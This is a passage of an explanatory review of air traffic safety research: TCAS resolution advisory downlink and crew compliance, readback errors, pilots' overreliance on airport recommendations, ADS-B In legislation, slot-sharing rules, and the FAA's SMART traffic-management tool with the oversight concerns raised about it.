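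Luxembourg also adopted it in 2009, while France decided not to. According to a paper for an ICAO conference, three of the first seven users (Tokyo, Belfast and Cardiff) had disabled it. One reason was that it added another alert to screens that already had many.

Displaying an RA "for information only" leaves controllers to decide what to do before the pilot reports it. Under Hungarian rules, controllers must disregard the display when issuing a clearance and remain responsible for separation until the pilot reports the RA. In practice, they wait for that report. Czech controllers also remain responsible, but they are trained not to contradict the RA on the screen. Both practices are sensible, but they depend on a report that pilots often fail to make.

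The favourable reports from Prague and Budapest mostly reflect a lack of complaints. RAs are so rare that a safety benefit would be hard to detect at either centre. An estimate given at the 2009 workshop was about 18 encounters with an RA per day across Europe, so an individual controller would seldom see one.

This rarity also makes simulation harder. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* explains that controllers normally solve a conflict before TCAS reacts, so experimenters have to create an unrealistic number of RAs. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) describes later trials at Langen, Germany, which could not reproduce authentic RAs. The trials confirmed that the display was feasible but did not establish the best procedure or the size of the safety benefit. Nobody has yet shown that RA downlink prevents collisions. The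 case for it rests on the shorter delay, the better recall after mistakes and the reasonable expectation that a controller who knows about an RA will be less likely to contradict it.

### Stepping in only when something goes wrong

RAs are brief, and controllers must stay out of them. In the 1990s, planners proposed "free flight", in which crews would choose their own routes and keep clear of each other. Controllers would intervene only in unusual situations, and would have to judge for themselves when to do so. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, called this management by exception and tested it before anyone had built the system.

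Four controllers, an airline pilot and a dispatcher received mock pages from future rulebooks. The group stood in front of a still radar picture, marked possible movements on it and talked through a "future incident" with no time limit. In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio, just after its crew had reported starting to climb. Its altitude reports had also failed, and its collision avoidance equipment might have failed too.

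The participants could not agree on what the silent aircraft would do. One expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, and another expected it to hold near its destination until its scheduled arrival time. Someone suggested asking the airline's dispatcher whether engine data showed a climb, which would have taken a lot of coordination. They then considered how to protect the other aircraft.

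| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart | A sudden rush of work, and perhaps twice the spacing needed |
| Leave crews free to manoeuvre, but have them announce it first | Too many messages at the busiest moment |
| Control only the aircraft at the front | Nobody knows what those behind will do |
| Warn everyone about the silent aircraft | Nobody can say where it is going |

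After rejecting each proposal, one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another said that the approaching crews would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision avoidance displays. That was doubtful, because the equipment those displays relied on might have failed too.

Acting early failed because the controllers did not yet know which aircraft were at risk. They would have had to restrict many flights, with little evidence to justify it and more work than they could handle. Acting late would have given them better evidence but less time. They could then have instructed only a few aircraft, and in detail, while others nearby continued to choose their own paths. Dekker and Woods found the same pattern in other incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

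An alarm that alerts the controller when traffic passes a set limit does not remove this problem, because whoever chose the limit has already decided between early and late intervention. Dekker and Woods also separate an anomaly, something unusual in the traffic, from an exception, a sign that the people dealing with it are not coping. Software can detect two converging aircraft much more easily than it can tell whether their crews are coping. RA downlink has the same limitation, since it reports the conflict and not the crew's response.

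Experience may not teach controllers when to act, either. If they step in early and nothing happens, they cannot tell whether they prevented a collision or inconvenienced 20 flights for no reason. They may wait longer next time and become cautious again only after a close call.

Dekker and Woods recommend that automation show when it is having growing difficulty and why, so the controller can investigate the problem before taking over. They also suggest simpler ways to intervene, such as telling all aircraft to avoid a block of airspace instead of giving each a new route. Both proposals are sensible, but the study did not test them.

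The study was a discussion among six people about a system that did not exist, so it cannot show how often controllers would fail. The participants had no practice with the new rules and no software to help them. The result is stronger in one respect, because they had no time limit and still did not find an intervention they could agree on. The claim that training could never remove the dilemma is plausible, but a discussion among six people new to the system could not establish it.

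### Advice to pilots choosing an airport

Under free flight, controllers would have had to find out for themselves whether something was wrong. When a system recommends a decision, the concern is instead that people may stop looking for facts it has left out. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone and had to choose where to land when the planned destination was no longer suitable.

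The pilots had a tablet that listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. Zhang and colleagues divided them into four groups of eight, each with a different version:

- The basic version gave only the information.
- The recommendation version marked up to three airports once an emergency began.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, starting in normal flight, and never recommended one.
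- The combined version gave highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It used no machine learning, but it weighed so many criteria that a pilot could not easily work out why one airport ranked above another.

The first two emergencies were an engine failure after leaving Geneva and a passenger's heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle for the first and Casablanca for the second. Almost all the pilots chose those airports, including most of those who received no recommendation.

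In the third scenario, Hamburg airport had closed and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. The system did not take into account that many other flights would also be diverting there. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
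|---|---|
| Basic | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

The researchers had told every pilot that the AI ignored anything not shown in the table. Six of the eight who received only recommendations still overlooked the traffic. The other two thought of it after setting the recommendations aside and reasoning independently. A general warning beforehand about the system's limits was evidently not enough to make most pilots look for the missing fact when they needed it.

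Only the difference between the recommendation and basic versions was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a strict correction for the three comparisons. The experiment does not show that continuous support is safer than recommendations, because with groups this small, a gap at least as large as six against four would appear about 30% of the time even if the two were equally safe.

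The highlights could also mislead pilots by giving too much weight to accurate but minor facts. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the system marked in red. Pilots with the basic version mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all. Many of those who saw the red markings found them hard to ignore, although they judged the runways safe. One said this was partly why Hanover had looked attractive.

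### Accepting advice and judging it

This experiment also shows why how often pilots accept advice is a poor measure of its quality. Across the three emergencies, the pilots who received only recommendations chose the system's first choice 22 times out of 24, but in six of those 22 cases they had overlooked the traffic at Hanover. Pilots with the basic version, which gave no recommendation, chose the same airports 15 times out of 24, so much of the agreement did not depend on the advice.

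Correct reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, so an experiment has to include both. Zhang and colleagues gave pilots two good recommendations, which gave them reason to trust the system, and then a flawed one. In daily use, a real system might be wrong much less often than one time in three, and its benefits could then outweigh the harm. But pilots would also have fewer reminders to check it.

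Explaining the advice does not reliably prevent overreliance. In research that Zhang and colleagues review, mostly on simple tasks with non-experts, explanations often increased blind trust, although one study found conditions in which they reduced it. Showing the system's confidence has worked better, but only if that confidence is lower when the system is more likely to be wrong. Making people decide before they see the advice also reduces overreliance, but people dislike it and get no help while they are deciding.

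Continuous support is meant to give that help earlier. In the heart attack scenario, many pilots with the combined version had already chosen Casablanca during normal flight as their destination in an urgent emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their own plan. They decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who received only recommendations, though this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Preparation helped less after the engine failure, because the aircraft had moved on during the several minutes it took to handle the failure. It did not speed up the Hamburg decision, for which most pilots had prepared the wrong kind of plan.

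Recommendations alone saved the least time. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than those with the basic version, compared with 99 seconds for continuous support and 119 for the combination. Pilots who receive a recommendation without having prepared still have to check it.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the main benefit was having the information in one place, which even the basic version provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations useful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. The pilots' questions about the system were mostly practical. Seventeen asked what the figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted its criteria.

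Designers could answer those questions with clearer labels, without explaining the formula. Labels would not have told pilots about the traffic at Hanover, because the system had no data on it. A warning such as "traffic at this airport not checked", shown beside the recommendation, might have prompted pilots to ask the controller, but the researchers did not test one. They also could not see what a second pilot would have noticed. Thirty of the participants were first officers, who normally make such decisions with a captain. One participant compared the system to a captain who announces a preferred airport before asking the first officer's opinion, and suggested that the system wait until the pilots had made their own decision.

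## Shared traffic data and messages in everyday flying

Zhang and colleagues decided in advance that one recommendation in three would be flawed. On ordinary flights, researchers have to measure how often messages and warnings fail. They can do this without relying on anyone to report the failures, because control centres routinely record their radio frequencies and radar tracks.

### Wrong readbacks

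A readback protects against mishearing only if the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller notices when the repetition is wrong. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) checked both steps in ten hours of en route radio traffic from June 2016. The sample covered busy and quiet periods and contained 3,816 transmissions, in which controllers gave 1,169 instructions and clearances.

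Pilots read back nine of these wrongly, or 0.77%. Eight errors were in a radio frequency and one was in an altitude. Controllers corrected seven and missed two, so on average one error went uncorrected every five hours. A 1993 study by Cardosi found almost the same error rate, 0.76%, and controllers missed 11% of the errors. The error rate therefore looks fairly reliable, but the share that controllers miss does not, because two out of nine could easily occur by chance if the true share were 5% or 50%.

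Another study found a rate five times as high. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analysed 51 hours of recordings from five US en route centres and found errors in about 4% of pilots' responses. They had asked for recordings from periods with many international flights, and they divided messages into much smaller parts than the other study did. They counted "Contact Minneapolis Center 118.8" as six pieces of information, any of which a pilot could get wrong. The two rates measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that pilots improved between 2006 and 2016.

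A further 67% of responses in the 2006 recordings left something out. Many of these omissions were probably harmless, but some left the controller unsure what the pilot had understood. For example, "down to two five zero" could mean slowing to 250 knots or descending to flight level 250.

Pilots made more readback errors when a controller covered two or more topics, such as an altitude and a heading, in one transmission. More detail in a message increased omissions but had no significant effect on outright errors. Prinzo and colleagues recommended no more than three topics per transmission, and a separate transmission for any route clearance. Their results suggest that one topic would be safer still, but splitting every message would require more calls on a frequency that may already be crowded. Unfamiliar names also caused problems. Pilots asked for a repeat or a confirmation 112 times,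 and about two-thirds of these requests concerned messages that named a waypoint or a control facility.

The Kansas City frequencies were in use 35% of the time on average, ranging from 21% to 64%. They were busiest in heavy or complex traffic, storms and turbulence, which is also when pilots most need to ask for a different route or altitude.

### How crews respond to RAs

Crews do not read an RA back to anyone, so the best evidence of whether they followed it is how the aircraft moved. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least eight seconds and scored the 1,032 for which they had enough information.

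Two methods of scoring the responses gave different results. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed that the RA required. By this measure, crews followed 38% of RAs, responded too weakly to 24%, moved the opposite way in 34% and overdid the response in 5%. The lenient method compares the aircraft's change in vertical speed with the change it could have made by then, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react and a normal rate of acceleration. By this measure, crews followed 55%, responded too weakly to 31%, did not respond to 9% and moved the opposite way in 1%.

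The results depend heavily on what the RA required. The table combines the published counts for 270 RAs to climb or descend and 759 to level off.

| Response after 8 seconds | Climb or descend, strict | Climb or descend, lenient | Level off, strict | Level off, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 24% | 31% | 43% | 63% |
| Too weak | 61% | 39% | 11% | 28% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 23% | Not counted separately | 4% |
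| Opposite | 12% | 3% | 42% | Under 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

Nine in ten of the "opposite" responses under the strict method were to level-off RAs, and most of these crews were probably just slow. Suppose an aircraft is climbing towards its assigned level at 2,100 feet a minute when the RA begins. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and levels off at the standard rate will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds, and the strict method can count this as disobedience. When the researchers checked the responses again at 16 seconds, the share of opposite responses to RAs to stop climbing had fallen from 42% to 14%.

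The figures for climb and descend RAs are more worrying, because crews fully followed no more than about a third of them by either method. Allowing more time did not raise that share much. Across all types of RA, airline crews followed 59% by the lenient method and business-jet crews followed 40%.

Pilots report a smaller problem than the radar data show. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, in which 15% of resolution advisories (RAs) were not followed and 6% of responses were in the opposite direction. The main reason was that the crew could see the other aircraft. But the radar data also show poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. Part of the difference may be that a pilot who climbs at 900 feet a minute instead of the required 1,500 remembers following the RA.

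### What a weak response means for everyone else

In 84% of the European encounters, only one aircraft received an RA. If its crew responded weakly, no second avoidance manoeuvre made up for it. In the other 16%, both aircraft received an RA, and two weak responses would at least have moved them apart. Manoeuvring opposite to an RA is much more dangerous, as at Überlingen. If each crew independently has a 3% chance of going the wrong way, then in about 6% of encounters where both are told to climb or descend, one crew will go the wrong way while the other complies.

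A controller may not be able to tell whether a crew is responding to an RA. An aircraft climbing at 500 feet a minute gains only 83 feet in ten seconds. If the transponder rounds to 100 feet, the radar display might show no change, and RA downlink would not tell the controller whether the crew is responding.

Some aircraft fly without a working TCAS, and other crews get no indication of this. Michalski and Drozdowski checked 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. On 1.4% of them, TCAS was switched off, out of service or not installed. On another 0.6%, it spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no RAs. Crews could easily miss this setting because the display still shows nearby traffic. TCAS on other aircraft treats an aircraft in this mode as unequipped and does not coordinate with it. Some of these cases may have been faulty data transmissions,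 particularly when the problem appeared on the same aircraft for days.

### Data link in service

With data link, the pilot accepts or rejects an instruction by pressing a button instead of reading it back aloud, but the exchange can take much longer than a radio call. Under RCP 240, an ICAO performance standard used for closely spaced traffic over oceans, 95% of exchanges must finish within 210 seconds and 99.9% within 240, including the pilot's response. An airliner at 480 knots covers 32 nautical miles in 240 seconds. Many exchanges are quicker, but a controller cannot count on a fast answer. The Kansas City pilots, who replied by voice, began responding to a frequency change an average of eight seconds after the controller started speaking.

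Data link is therefore best for routine messages, which take up much of the radio time. The FAA planned to start using it for US en route traffic at Kansas City in 2019, and the recordings were meant to provide a baseline. Half of the controllers' instructions there were frequency changes. Together with replies to crews checking in, these made up 61% of controllers' transmissions. The first version of the system could carry frequency changes and altitude instructions, and all nine readback errors in the sample involved one or the other. In principle, it could have prevented all nine if every aircraft had the equipment. If only half had it and errors were evenly spread, about half the errors would remain.

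Text messages could also help when aircraft lose radio contact. Lennertz and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 1,315 incident reports, in which controllers lost contact with commercial aircraft for an average of 16 minutes and with private and other general aviation aircraft for an average of 25. Crews are often on the wrong frequency because they misheard the right one, dialled it wrongly or accepted a change meant for another aircraft. A text message goes only to the selected aircraft and stays available for the pilot to check. Controllers can also text the right frequency to a crew they can't reach by radio. At present, one remedy is to telephone the airline and ask it to pass on a message.

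Other errors remain with data link, and some take a new form. Controllers can still choose the wrong frequency, select the wrong aircraft or send a clearance by accident, and pilots can misread the text. Controllers can also still forget to send the message. In an analysis of lost contact around Kansas City, the controller had failed to issue the frequency change in 22% of cases and issued the wrong one in 14%. Equipment faults accounted for another 24%.

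The most debated change is the silent handover, in which a controller tells a crew to "monitor" the next frequency and the crew switches over without calling. This saves two radio calls, but the next controller does not hear the crew confirm that it is listening or state its altitude. Some people fear that lost contact will become more common or take longer to discover. Lennertz and colleagues give no figures but reply that parts of Australia, New Zealand and Canada have used silent handovers successfully for many years. As with other data link messages, nearby crews cannot overhear the exchange.

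### ADS-B In in the cockpit

Data link changes how controllers and crews exchange instructions, while ADS-B In gives crews traffic information directly. A typical display places the crew's own aircraft at the centre and shows the direction, distance and relative altitude of others. More capable systems also give spoken alerts like those in the NTSB's simulation. Some systems are built into the cockpit, and others are portable receivers connected to a tablet. This difference can affect whether a crew hears the alerts. The Black Hawk crew over the Potomac had a portable receiver but could not hear its alerts through their helmets.

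ADS-B In is still voluntary in the United States, and its safety effect is difficult to measure because owners who pay for it may also fly newer aircraft, train more often or take fewer risks. Suppose that aircraft with it have six accidents per 100,000 flight hours and aircraft without it have ten. If the equipped aircraft would have had seven without the receiver, then the receiver accounts for only one of the four fewer accidents, and differences between the owners account for the other three. The receivers can also show weather, so a lower overall accident rate would not prove that the traffic display prevented collisions.

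A useful check would be to compare how often equipped and unequipped aircraft have accidents that neither traffic nor weather information could prevent, such as mechanical engine failures. If equipped aircraft also had fewer of those, the difference would probably come from the owners or their aircraft. Portable receivers complicate any such comparison because an aircraft's records may not show whether the pilot carried one.

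The NTSB bases its case for requiring ADS-B In on the known limits of looking out of the window and on its simulation of the Potomac collision. Both are good reasons to expect a benefit, but neither measures how many accidents the equipment prevents in everyday use.

### The dispute over requiring it

After the collision, the NTSB recommended that every aircraft flying where ADS-B Out is compulsory also have ADS-B In, with a traffic display and audible alerts. It recommended the same for military aircraft. Two bills in Congress differed in the scope of their requirements.

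The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025. In February 2026, the bill fell one vote short in the House, where the procedure used required a two-thirds majority. House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB wrote to them that it could not support that bill as introduced, partly because the bill did not fully carry out the ADS-B In recommendation. The House passed a version of the ALERT Act in April.

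Negotiators then had to reconcile the two. On 18 November, Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that they had agreed on ADS-B In but not on the military provisions. The leaders of the four committees involved announced a full agreement on 7 December. Congress had not passed it by the next day (IANS, *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal*, 2026), but both chambers were expected to consider it within a larger year-end package (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026).

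The agreement would have these main effects:

- Aircraft that must have ADS-B Out would also need working ADS-B In by 31 December 2031, with exceptions for some special and experimental aircraft.
- Larger passenger aircraft and certain others would need a system built into the cockpit. Some operators of existing aircraft could get up to two more years for this.
- Some other aircraft could use portable receivers, as Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, reported.
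- Military aircraft could no longer turn off ADS-B Out on routine or proficiency flights, or when carrying other federal officials, by claiming a "sensitive government mission". Special-mission aircraft would keep an exception.

The terms suggest how negotiators dealt with the burdens on different groups. Portable receivers are cheaper for private owners than a new panel display. The extension would give airlines more time to modify aircraft already in service. The military's main difficulty is security, because anyone with a suitable receiver can follow an aircraft that broadcasts its position. That is a good reason to exempt a secret mission but a weak one to exempt a training flight past a busy airport. In the statement *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), Democratic members of the Senate Commerce Committee accuse the military of having "exploited" the exemption.

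The military provisions took longest to settle, but they would probably have made less difference over the Potomac than the requirement for ADS-B In. The NTSB found that the helicopter's missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. Direct broadcasts matter more where poor coverage prevents ground stations from relaying an aircraft's position.

The NTSB sees portable receivers as the weak point, because they meet its aim only if pilots can hear the alerts, which depends on how they connect the device to their headsets. The long deadline is another drawback. Crews could still be flying without ADS-B In nearly seven years after the collision, and the FAA would have a year from enactment just to propose the detailed rule. Other parts of the agreement would proceed separately, including a nationwide review of helicopter routes and a plan for introducing ACAS X. By early December 2026,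 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations from the accident remained open.

### What field data can and cannot show

Recordings of everyday flying give the rates that accident reports lack, but they capture only some errors. Counts of readback errors miss cases where a pilot reads back an altitude correctly and then enters the wrong one, or repeats exactly what the controller said when the controller meant something else. Radar shows that an aircraft climbed too slowly, but not whether the crew misunderstood the resolution advisory, distrusted it or had the other aircraft in sight.

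The data also do not show what would have happened if people had acted differently. In the closest encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, five aircraft whose crews followed an RA to climb or descend cleared the other aircraft vertically by an average of about 450 feet. The average was about 310 feet for 23 weak responses and 230 feet for ten responses in the opposite direction. This is consistent with following the RA being helpful, but there were few cases and the encounters may have differed from the start.

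The pattern was reversed for RAs to stop climbing. Six crews who followed them passed with an average gap of 615 feet, compared with 872 feet for seven classed as going the opposite way. Many of these aircraft were probably already due to level off a safe distance apart, and the crews reacted late without losing much separation, so the larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that disobeying was safer.

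A better comparison would follow the same operators over time. If airlines install ADS-B In at different dates before 2031, researchers could compare each airline's close encounters before and after installation, and use airlines that had not yet installed it to account for changes in traffic. They would have to count RAs or losses of separation because collisions are too rare. But an airline might introduce new training along with the new displays, and the figures alone could not separate their effects.

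## Shared planning data: airline schedules and the FAA's SMART tool

Airlines and air traffic managers settle much of a flight's route and timing before the plane leaves the gate. The airline knows which flights it is about to cancel and which delays would strand the most connecting passengers, while traffic managers know how many aircraft an airport or a block of airspace can handle over the next few hours. In the 1990s, US airlines often withheld their information because the rules put airlines that shared it at a disadvantage. An effort to change those rules led to Collaborative Decision Making (CDM), in which airlines and air traffic managers share schedule and capacity data to plan around shortages.

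### Why airlines kept quiet about cancellations

When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft an airport can land, the FAA holds flights at their departure airports so they do not have to circle on arrival. It assigns each flight a landing slot and works back from that time to set a departure time. If the FAA's list includes a flight that the airline has already decided to cancel, that flight's slot can go unused while other aircraft wait.

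Under the old rules, the FAA assigned slots based on the latest information it had. An airline that reported a cancellation early could lose the slot. One that reported a late flight could get a later slot plus a share of the airport's own delay. People in the industry called this the "double penalty".

Suppose an airport normally lands one aircraft every five minutes, and bad weather halves the rate to one every ten. Eight flights are due between 12:00 and 12:35. Airline A operates every second flight, and other airlines operate the rest.

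| Airline A's flights | Scheduled | Slot | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12:05 | 12:10 | 5 min |
| A2 | 12:15 | 12:30 | 15 min |
| A3 | 12:25 | 12:50 | 25 min |
| A4 | 12:35 | 13:10 | 35 min |

Airline A decides to cancel flight A2. Its other three flights have a total of 65 minutes of delay, and the rules determine whether cancelling A2 reduces that total.

| What airline A does | Who uses the 12:30 slot | Airline A's delay | Delay for the other four flights |
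|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | Nobody | 65 min | 60 min |
| Reports under the old rule | Another airline | 65 min | 30 min |
| Reports, then keeps and reuses the slot | A3 | 25 min | 60 min |

In the second case, two flights from other airlines move up, and a later flight from another airline takes the slot they leave. In the third, A3 moves to 12:30 and A4 takes A3's old slot at 12:50, which frees the 13:10 slot for somebody else.

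Reporting under the old rule therefore gains airline A nothing and saves its competitors 30 minutes. It could even leave A worse off than waiting, because airlines could already swap their own flights between slots they held. If A waited until the FAA had issued the slots before cancelling A2, it could move A3 and A4 up and cut its delay to 25 minutes, 40 minutes less than if it had reported early. In practice, some of A's flights might also have moved up when the FAA recalculated the list, but A could not count on it.

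In January 1998, the FAA began trying new rules at San Francisco and Newark that assigned slots from the published schedule, so an airline kept its claim to a slot whatever it reported. If the airline could not use a vacant slot, software looked for a swap with another airline. Suppose airline A has a vacant slot at 12:30, but its flight A3 cannot arrive before 12:45 and its flight A4 is not due until 12:35. Another airline's flight moves up from 12:40 to 12:30, and A4 takes the 12:40 slot. Airline A's delay falls from 65 to 35 minutes, and the other airline saves ten minutes.

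A shared display could not have solved this problem by itself, because the airlines were penalised for sharing the data. Unlike the students in the hidden-profile experiments, who failed to share facts even though they had nothing to lose by sharing them, the airlines needed a rule that removed the penalty.

The best signs that the new rules are working would be airlines reporting cancellations earlier than they used to and fewer slots going unused. Software can also add up the minutes that flights gain when they change slots, but that total is a weaker measure because it would include airline A's 40 minutes, which A could also have gained under the old rules by waiting.

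### Who knows the traffic and who chooses the route

Airlines and traffic managers also had to agree on routes, and researchers measured the effects of shifting authority over them. *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System* (Smith, McCoy and Orasanu, 2001) describes three arrangements in the United States. At first, traffic managers told airlines which route a flight could take. From 1992, an airline could ask the FAA's national command centre for a different route, and a specialist there checked with the regional centres before answering. From 1995, airlines could file the routes they preferred, within limits, and controllers changed them in flight only if a problem arose.

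Under the 1992 arrangement, traffic managers still made the decision, and they knew where traffic was likely to build up. Dispatchers, who knew what each route would cost the airline, could now argue for a different route. One airline made about 15,000 requests in a year and got approval for 75% of them, saving an estimated 13.4 million pounds of fuel, or nearly 1,200 pounds per approved flight. Smith and colleagues attribute part of this success to the routine contact, which taught each side what the other had to consider. But the requests needed extra staff, and airlines thought traffic managers were sometimes too cautious.

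After the 1995 change, dispatchers no longer had to ask. They gained control over routes but didn't have the traffic managers' knowledge of bottlenecks, and one compared the job to "shooting ducks in the dark". Another described flights from Washington to Cincinnati that the airline planned at 35,000 or 39,000 feet. Controllers often held them at 23,000 to 27,000 feet because of crossing traffic, but nobody warned the airline beforehand.

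Smith and colleagues collected five months of data from a major airline, whose computer predicted that its chosen routes would save 17.7 million pounds of fuel compared with the FAA's. They examined 267 regular flights that had used such routes at least 20 times. On 94 of these (35%), the aircraft routinely burned more fuel than predicted. Chance alone would have produced about 13 such results at the 5% significance level they used. For about a fifth of the 94, the extra fuel exceeded the expected saving. One flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to San Diego was meant to save 759 pounds, but on average it burned 254 pounds more than the prediction for the FAA's route.

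To find out why, four students tracked flights from Los Angeles to Dallas/Fort Worth in the summer of 1996. Many had flight plans that passed north of White Sands, a block of restricted airspace in New Mexico. When too many aircraft were heading for the same approach to Dallas, traffic managers sent some of them around the south side instead. They rerouted between 33% and 39% of the flights due in the noon rush. One of those flights burned about 1,500 extra pounds of fuel each time it was rerouted.

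The airline's computer may have predicted fuel use inaccurately for some flights whatever route they took, which weakens the fuel comparison. The students' observations make rerouting a convincing explanation for the excess fuel use on the Los Angeles route, but they don't show how much of the excess it explains on other routes. Most of the 267 flights did not routinely exceed their predictions, so the 1995 change probably still saved fuel overall, but less than the airline expected. Dispatchers could have chosen better routes with a forecast of where traffic would build up, which the FAA now wants to provide.

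### What SMART does

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is the FAA's AI planning tool. The FAA started using it around Washington on 21 September 2026 and announced on 10 November that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres. Air Space Intelligence, the software company that develops SMART, won a 12-year, $875 million contract in June. According to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's announcement of that contract, SMART is part of a larger platform that will become the technical backbone of the national command centre.

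The FAA wants SMART to fix two information gaps. The first is between airlines and the FAA. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, they often plan from different data and on different timelines, so a conflict may not show up until a flight is at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. The second is inside the FAA, where staff have had to gather weather and capacity data from many screens and spreadsheets. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said that none of the agency's facilities could see the whole national picture "in a unified way" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*).

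SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It forecasts where demand will exceed capacity and suggests changes to schedules and routes. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that SMART is meant to give staff hours or days to consider these changes. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the initial plan was to use SMART to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather.

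Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes how a recommendation reaches the people who handle the traffic:

1. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
3. Local managers decide whether to act on them.

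Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Pilots have no part in these steps and would presumably see only the resulting new route or departure time.

It is less clear whether controllers can reject the recommendations. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that controllers can "heed or ignore" them, but according to Pope, local managers make that choice. This matters if a manager accepts a recommendation that a controller thinks is wrong.

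The company already had a similar product, Flyways, which suggests routes to airline dispatchers. Alaska Airlines has used it since 2021 and told Rose that it saves tens of thousands of hours in the air and about a million gallons of fuel a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even 20,000 hours would mean only 50 gallons saved per hour, while a Boeing 737 burns roughly 750 gallons an hour at cruise. The airline may have calculated the two figures differently or over different periods. Its dispatchers were sceptical at first, but a manager said they quickly changed their minds after seeing the results. Planning for one airline is simpler than planning for all of them, because its dispatchers do not have to decide which competitor should give way.

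### The FAA's first results

When it announced the expansion, the FAA said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons over 50 days. The trial was small, with fewer than four flights a day rerouted across three major airports.

The fuel saving is plausible for a ten-minute difference. Eight gallons a minute is about what a large regional jet burns in cruise, and many such jets use Reagan National. But neither Pope nor Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports what the FAA compared the flights with. The FAA could have compared each flight's actual time and fuel with a forecast for its original route, one forecast with another, or the flights with similar ones on other days.

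The choice of comparison could change the result considerably. The San Diego flight's predicted saving of about 113 gallons turned into a loss. If the FAA's 80 gallons is the difference between two forecasts, later reroutes could have reduced the actual saving in the same way. An average for the rerouted flights also leaves out any delay they caused other aircraft by joining a busier route.

A randomised trial could settle much of this. The FAA could act on a randomly chosen half of the suitable recommendations, hold back the other half and compare the flights' actual times and fuel use. If arrival delays vary by about 30 minutes from flight to flight, 180 flights in each group would be enough to detect a ten-minute saving. To detect effects on other aircraft, the FAA could randomise by day instead, but the trial would need to be longer. Such a trial could measure efficiency but not rare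 safety problems.

### Objections and the FAA's replies

The controllers' union says it had no part in designing or testing SMART. In a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause the tool. They said they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that several sources had told them frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all.

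In the letter, the lawmakers also raised automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice, particularly when they are overworked. They asked at least 18 questions, including which AI models SMART uses, how it performs when data are missing, and whether staff can override a recommendation after a local manager has accepted it. They also asked whether the government had classified SMART as "high-impact" AI. Federal guidance puts AI used in traffic control systems in that category, which requires testing before deployment, an independently reviewed impact assessment and training for operators.

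Days later, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* that the lawmakers worried SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually means that a language model makes something up, but the FAA describes SMART mainly as a forecasting tool. Such a tool could be wrong in more ordinary ways, for example by using an outdated figure for an airport's capacity.

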